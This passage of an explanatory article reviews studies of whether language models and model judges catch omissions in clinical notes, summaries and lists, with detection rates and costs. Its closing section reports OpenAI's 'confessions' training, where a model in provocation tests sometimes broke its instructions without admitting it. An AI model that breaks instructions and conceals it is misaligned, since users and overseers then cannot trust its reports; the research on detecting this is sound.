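| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 52.1 |

The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A marker would also help a person by showing where to look, and the researchers didn't measure what the models attended to. The model is also given the original text, where the missing line still has keys, so it could search the copy for each original line and detect the gap when a search fails. Models that reason at length before answering may do something similar, since their reasoning was often several times as long as the document. But turning this reasoning on raised the scores of the two models tested with and without it by only about 8 percent.

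The 14 models tested in *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* all date from early 2025 or before, and the benchmark's website lists no others. Current models may do much better. Even a perfect score would prove little about ordinary drafts, as Fu and colleagues point out, because a user seldom has a complete version to compare with the incomplete one.

### Model judges and clinical notes

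Fox and colleagues tested a more realistic task, in which a model judge reads a consultation transcript and assesses a note written in different words. They built 500 pairs of notes. One note in each pair was complete, judged against a list of facts from the transcript, and the other was a copy with one planted error. They removed a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered something in the other 202. Their main results use 495 of the pairs.

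They measured how well a judge could tell the two notes apart with

paired discrimination = share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + half the share of ties

A judge that gives every note 9 out of 10 produces only ties, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

The researchers tried eight versions of the judge, all using the same GPT model without extended reasoning. The versions differed in whether they asked about missing content as well as false content, whether they wanted a yes or no or a score from 0 to 10, and whether they asked once or eight times. Across the eight versions, discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Four of them show the pattern:

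| What the judge did | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Checked for false content, yes or no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Checked for false and missing content, yes or no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Checked for false and missing content, score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 |
| Checked for false and missing content, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 |

In real use, the judge has only one note and must decide whether to flag it. The two yes-or-no versions that asked about missing content flagged 40 and 42 percent of the notes with an omission, but they also flagged 32 percent of the complete ones. The best version that gave scores flagged 8.3 percent of the incomplete notes and 6.5 percent of the complete ones.

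Rewording the prompt helped only a little. The researchers' company already used a judge whose prompt included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13 to 26 percent, and false alarms stayed at 12 percent. Asking eight times instead of once raised discrimination on omissions by an average of 0.036. An automated search for better prompts produced gains, but they disappeared on notes that hadn't been used in the search.

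Model judges can do better than this at finding omissions. When Fox and colleagues let a simple judge reason at length, its discrimination on a subset of the pairs rose from 0.570 to 0.670. A Gemini model, which always reasons to some extent, flagged about 20 percent of the notes with omissions and no more than 4 percent of the complete ones. Both models were still much better at spotting added or altered content.

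### Listing the facts before checking the note

The biggest improvement came from replacing one open question with many specific ones, such as whether the note records a penicillin allergy. Fox and colleagues' system works in four steps:

1. A model reads the transcript without the note and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second pass removes duplicates and facts that the transcript doesn't support, then grades the rest by importance.
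3. A model checks the note for each fact in turn.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

This system caught 24.6 percent of the notes with an omission (72 of 293) and raised false alarms on 2.7 percent of the complete ones (3 of 112). It did better on critical omissions, catching 39.7 percent. Nearly half of the planted omissions were less serious, and the system's last step is designed to mostly ignore those.

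Flagging notes that cover a low share of the facts works badly. One missing fact among 38 lowers the share by only 2.6 percentage points. Complete notes averaged 95.3 percent, because the checker judged some facts absent or only partly present, and notes with an omission averaged 92.9 percent. On one subset, flagging any note with a critical fact judged absent caught 20.6 percent of incomplete notes, while a cut-off on average coverage caught 7.6 percent with the same number of false alarms.

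A second method uses a single prompt that tells the model to list the facts and then check each one. The automatic search had found this prompt earlier, but the prompt performed poorly then because the model had no room to write the list. With extended reasoning, the model caught 36.9 percent of the notes with an omission and falsely flagged 6.2 percent of the complete ones, based on the majority verdict of three runs. Single runs caught slightly more of the notes with an omission but falsely flagged up to 9.8 percent of the complete ones.

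A call costs about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the four-step system. But it returns only a score, so the doctor has to look for the gap herself, whereas the four-step system names the missing fact.

To test which part of the method matters most, the researchers also gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for a single score. Its discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list gave 0.786, so the list accounts for about a third of the improvement and the separate verdicts account for the rest.

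### What a flag tells the reader

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 notes and 150 of them have an omission, close to the strict count in the scribe audit. With the detection and false-alarm rates above, the two methods would give these results:

| | Four-step system | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete notes flagged | 37 | 55 |
| Complete notes flagged | 23 | 53 |
| Share of flagged notes that are incomplete | 62% | 51% |
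| Share of unflagged notes that are complete | 88% | 89% |

A flagged note is worth following up, since it has a more than 50 percent chance of containing an omission, compared with 15 percent for all notes. Unflagged notes are only 3 or 4 percentage points more likely to be complete than the 85 percent average. A doctor who reads them less carefully could easily miss more additional omissions than the check helps to catch.

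Both methods almost always fail to flag a removed statement when the same fact appears elsewhere in the note. In 57 pairs, the researchers removed the main statement of a fact but left a second one, usually under a different heading. The four-step system flagged none of these notes and the single prompt flagged four. As with the misplaced details in the scribe audit, it is debatable whether such a fact counts as missing.

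The flagging rates also changed on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes, 87 of which had a confirmed omission. The four-step system flagged 52 percent of those 87 notes and 22 percent of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85 percent and 44 percent. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably real gaps, because the audit had counted omissions strictly. With a new cut-off chosen for these notes, the single prompt caught 32 percent of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. A clinic that adopted either method would therefore have to use its own notes to set the cut-off.

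The researchers work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI output, and they designed the four-step system themselves. The physician who checked samples of the results is the lead author, and no independent clinician has confirmed that the planted omissions are real documentation failures. The test may also favour their system, because they built the test by listing facts from the transcript, as the system does. They reply that a crude fact-listing method with different prompts distinguished the pairs about as well. They have released the prompts, the constructed notes and the judges' answers on those notes, so others can check the main results.

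Neither method removes the need to check for false statements. The four-step system scored only 0.661 on added or altered content, because an output can include an invented symptom and still contain every listed fact.

### Can models write complete lists?

A fact list can have omissions too. Fox and colleagues' extraction step recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had listed for the same consultations, so the lists were probably not the main weakness there. But Chen and colleagues found that models often write incomplete lists, even for simple tasks.

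Researchers showed models 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models were better at judging one word at a time than at listing every word that fitted. In one family of open models, the F1 score for judging rose from 0.60 in the smallest model to 0.77 in the largest, while the score for listing rose from 0.26 to 0.48. When the researchers asked for the rule as a short program instead, the models scored about 0.99. So when a simple rule defines what an answer should include, it is better to have the model write a program and run it.

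Chen and colleagues also planted errors in finished lists and had models review them. The models spotted wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. They also reported errors in correct lists, so some of those detections were luck. After subtracting these false alarms, detection was 30 percentage points for wrong entries and 9 for missing ones (confidence interval −1 to 20). Because that interval includes zero, the models may not have been able to spot missing entries at all.

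Most of these tests didn't allow the models to reason first. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 listed the qualifying words almost as well as it judged whether a given word qualified. Reasoning brought no such improvement when it wrote tests for computer programs, where the instructions are prose and examples rather than a simple rule. Listing what a discharge summary should contain is closer to the programming task.

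### Learning from doctors' old summaries

Hospitals already have many examples of what doctors consider worth including. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used records of 5,000 hospital stays and the summaries doctors wrote for them before language models were widely used. GPT-5-mini labelled each of the 2.9 million sentences in the records by whether the doctor's summary reflected it, and a smaller model learned to predict those labels.

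For a new patient, the smaller model picks the 100 sentences a doctor would most likely use. A language model then checks whether the AI summary covers each one, and the system lists any that are missing. The process takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary.

Lin and colleagues compared this system with one that used GPT-5-mini to judge importance. For each of 25 stays, two clinicians reviewed the top ten suggestions from each system without knowing which system had made them. The trained system found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one clinician confirmed, and the GPT-5-mini system found 3.3. The clinicians saw a short AI-written explanation beside every suggestion, which may have made both systems look better.

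This comparison shows how many suggestions were useful but not how many omissions the system missed. Records of the stays in the test set averaged about 595 sentences, of which 37 percent, or about 220, were labeled as belonging in the summary. A list of 100 can't include them all, although many sentences in a hospital record repeat the same facts.

The system can also learn doctors' bad habits. If doctors rarely mention that a patient lives alone, the model will learn to rank such sentences low. When an AI summary then leaves this out, the system probably won't flag it, even if it matters for sending the patient home.

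### The CARE flagging rule

CARE, the system that Bedi and colleagues developed, shows the reader the source sentences that a summary seems to have left out. GPT-5-mini rates each source sentence five times for importance, as essential (1), relevant (0.5) or not relevant (0). It also rates five times how well the summary covers the sentence, as covered (1), partly covered (0.5) or omitted (0). CARE averages each set of ratings and flags the sentence if

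importance ≥ τ and 1 − coverage ≥ γ

where τ and γ are thresholds. Suppose a sentence about a penicillin allergy is rated essential four times and relevant once, so its importance is 0.9. If it is rated omitted four times and partly covered once, its coverage is 0.1. With both thresholds at 0.6, CARE would flag it, because 0.9 and 1 − 0.1 are both above 0.6.

Bedi and colleagues set the thresholds using documents in which GPT-5 had already labelled the omissions. They wanted to leave no more than 15 percent of a document's omissions unflagged on average. They tried pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, roughly from those that flag the most sentences to those that flag the fewest, and stopped at the first pair they couldn't be confident would meet the target. Of the pairs that passed, they used the one that gave readers the least to review.

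The importance and coverage thresholds have to be set together. When the researchers set the importance threshold first and then added the coverage threshold, between 19 and 50 percent of the omissions went unflagged, because the coverage threshold removed flags that the importance threshold had allowed.

The 15 percent target is an average, so it doesn't promise that any particular document is free of unflagged omissions. In the longer kinds of document, CARE left at least one omission unflagged in 56 to 94 percent of cases. It also gave readers a lot to look at:

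| Source | Sentences flagged per document | Share of the source |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 2 | 26% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 15 | 29% |
| Records of a hospital stay | 71 | 62% |
| Multiple notes, for a discharge summary | 236 | 66% |
| Biomedical articles | 122 | 72% |

A doctor who has to check 236 of 359 sentences might as well read the whole record. The list is this long partly because of how GPT-5 labeled omissions. The audit figures suggest that it counted 61 percent of the sentences in these records as omissions. If so, any system that flagged 85 percent of those omissions would have to flag about half of the record. A narrower standard of importance would shorten the list, but doctors would first have to agree on one.

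### Three clinicians and 75 reviews

Bedi and colleagues then tested whether CARE helps people. Three clinicians completed 75 reviews of AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays, 37 with CARE's flags and 38 without. The clinicians highlighted important content that was missing and edited the summaries.

| | Without CARE | With CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
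| Omissions flagged by CARE | – | 56.7% |
| Omissions highlighted or flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The main result, a rise from 50.4 to 79.0 percent, includes every omission that CARE flagged, even if the clinician did nothing about it. Clinicians' own detection rose by only 9.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), though all three clinicians improved. The other 18.7 points come from flagged omissions that the clinicians didn't highlight. They may have seen no need to highlight what CARE had already marked, disagreed with the flag, or overlooked it.

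The edited summaries show little sign of a benefit from CARE. A model was used to count the omissions left after editing, and the number had fallen by similar amounts with and without CARE. Clinicians didn't score the final summaries, so this comparison depends on the accuracy of the model's labels.

In the mammogram study, readers with software recalled fewer of the cancers it hadn't marked. The CARE trial showed no sign that clinicians stopped looking where there was no flag. CARE left 43.3 percent of the omissions unflagged, and clinicians found about half of those themselves (22.3 of the 43.3 percentage points), about the same rate as for all omissions in reviews without CARE. But the unflagged omissions may have been easier or harder to find than the rest, and the three clinicians may have searched harder than usual because they knew they were in a study.

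CARE also flagged a much smaller share of the omissions in the trial than in the main tests, where it flagged 89 to 92 percent. The review time of about 11 minutes may therefore not hold if CARE flags omissions at that higher rate.

### Highlights and the reader's own list

In 2024, researchers from MIT and Accenture tried a simpler aid, which was to highlight likely errors and omissions in text from a language model. Accenture staff who saw the coloured highlights caught more of both than colleagues who saw plain text. When the researchers also highlighted correct passages, people took noticeably longer. This suggests that highlights work best when there are few of them, which is a problem for a system that flags two thirds of a record. The experiment tested how people respond to helpful highlights, but a product would also have to find the omissions first.

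Readers can do something similar without software by writing down what a document should contain before they read it. In the consumer experiments, people who thought about their criteria first were less easily satisfied by a thin description. Reading the description first can shape the criteria, as it did for the students who read about the bicycle. A teacher who lists what a trip letter needs after reading the model's version is likely to think of the departure time, which it includes, sooner than the missing consent form.

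Fox and colleagues' system also lists the facts before it receives the note. The teacher should check the letter for each item on the list separately, because an overall impression can hide a missing item, as the average score did.

This method depends on what the reader knows. A teacher on her first trip may list five items when the letter needs ten. She could ask a model for a list before asking for the letter, preferably in a separate conversation so that the draft doesn't influence the list. The model may still leave the same item out of both. The benefit seen in the consumer experiments may also be smaller for AI drafts.

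### Training a model to confess

In December 2025, OpenAI described a way of training a model to report its own failures in what it calls confessions. After answering, the model writes a separate report in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, states whether it met each one, and mentions anything it was unsure about. During training, the report earns a reward only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it skipped a step.

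OpenAI tried this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. OpenAI's description suggests that this is a share of all cases. If so, it doesn't show how often the model confessed after breaking its instructions. For example, if the model broke them in 20 percent of cases, it failed to confess in 22 percent of those cases.

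The report's format suits missed instructions well. For the trip letter, the model would have to address each of the teacher's ten requirements, including the consent form, which is the kind of specific check that helped Fox and colleagues' judges. The format is less suited to omissions the model doesn't recognise. If the model didn't identify a kidney transplant assessment as relevant, it probably won't list it. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to confusion rather than deliberate concealment, and describes the work as a proof of concept. A confession also doesn't correct the answer, so the user still has to read the confession and fill the gap.

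For the teacher's 40 consent forms, the software that runs the agent could do a simpler check. It can record which files the model opens, so it could compare that record with the contents of the folder and show the teacher the names of the 15 forms the model never opened. This check doesn't depend on an honest report from the model.
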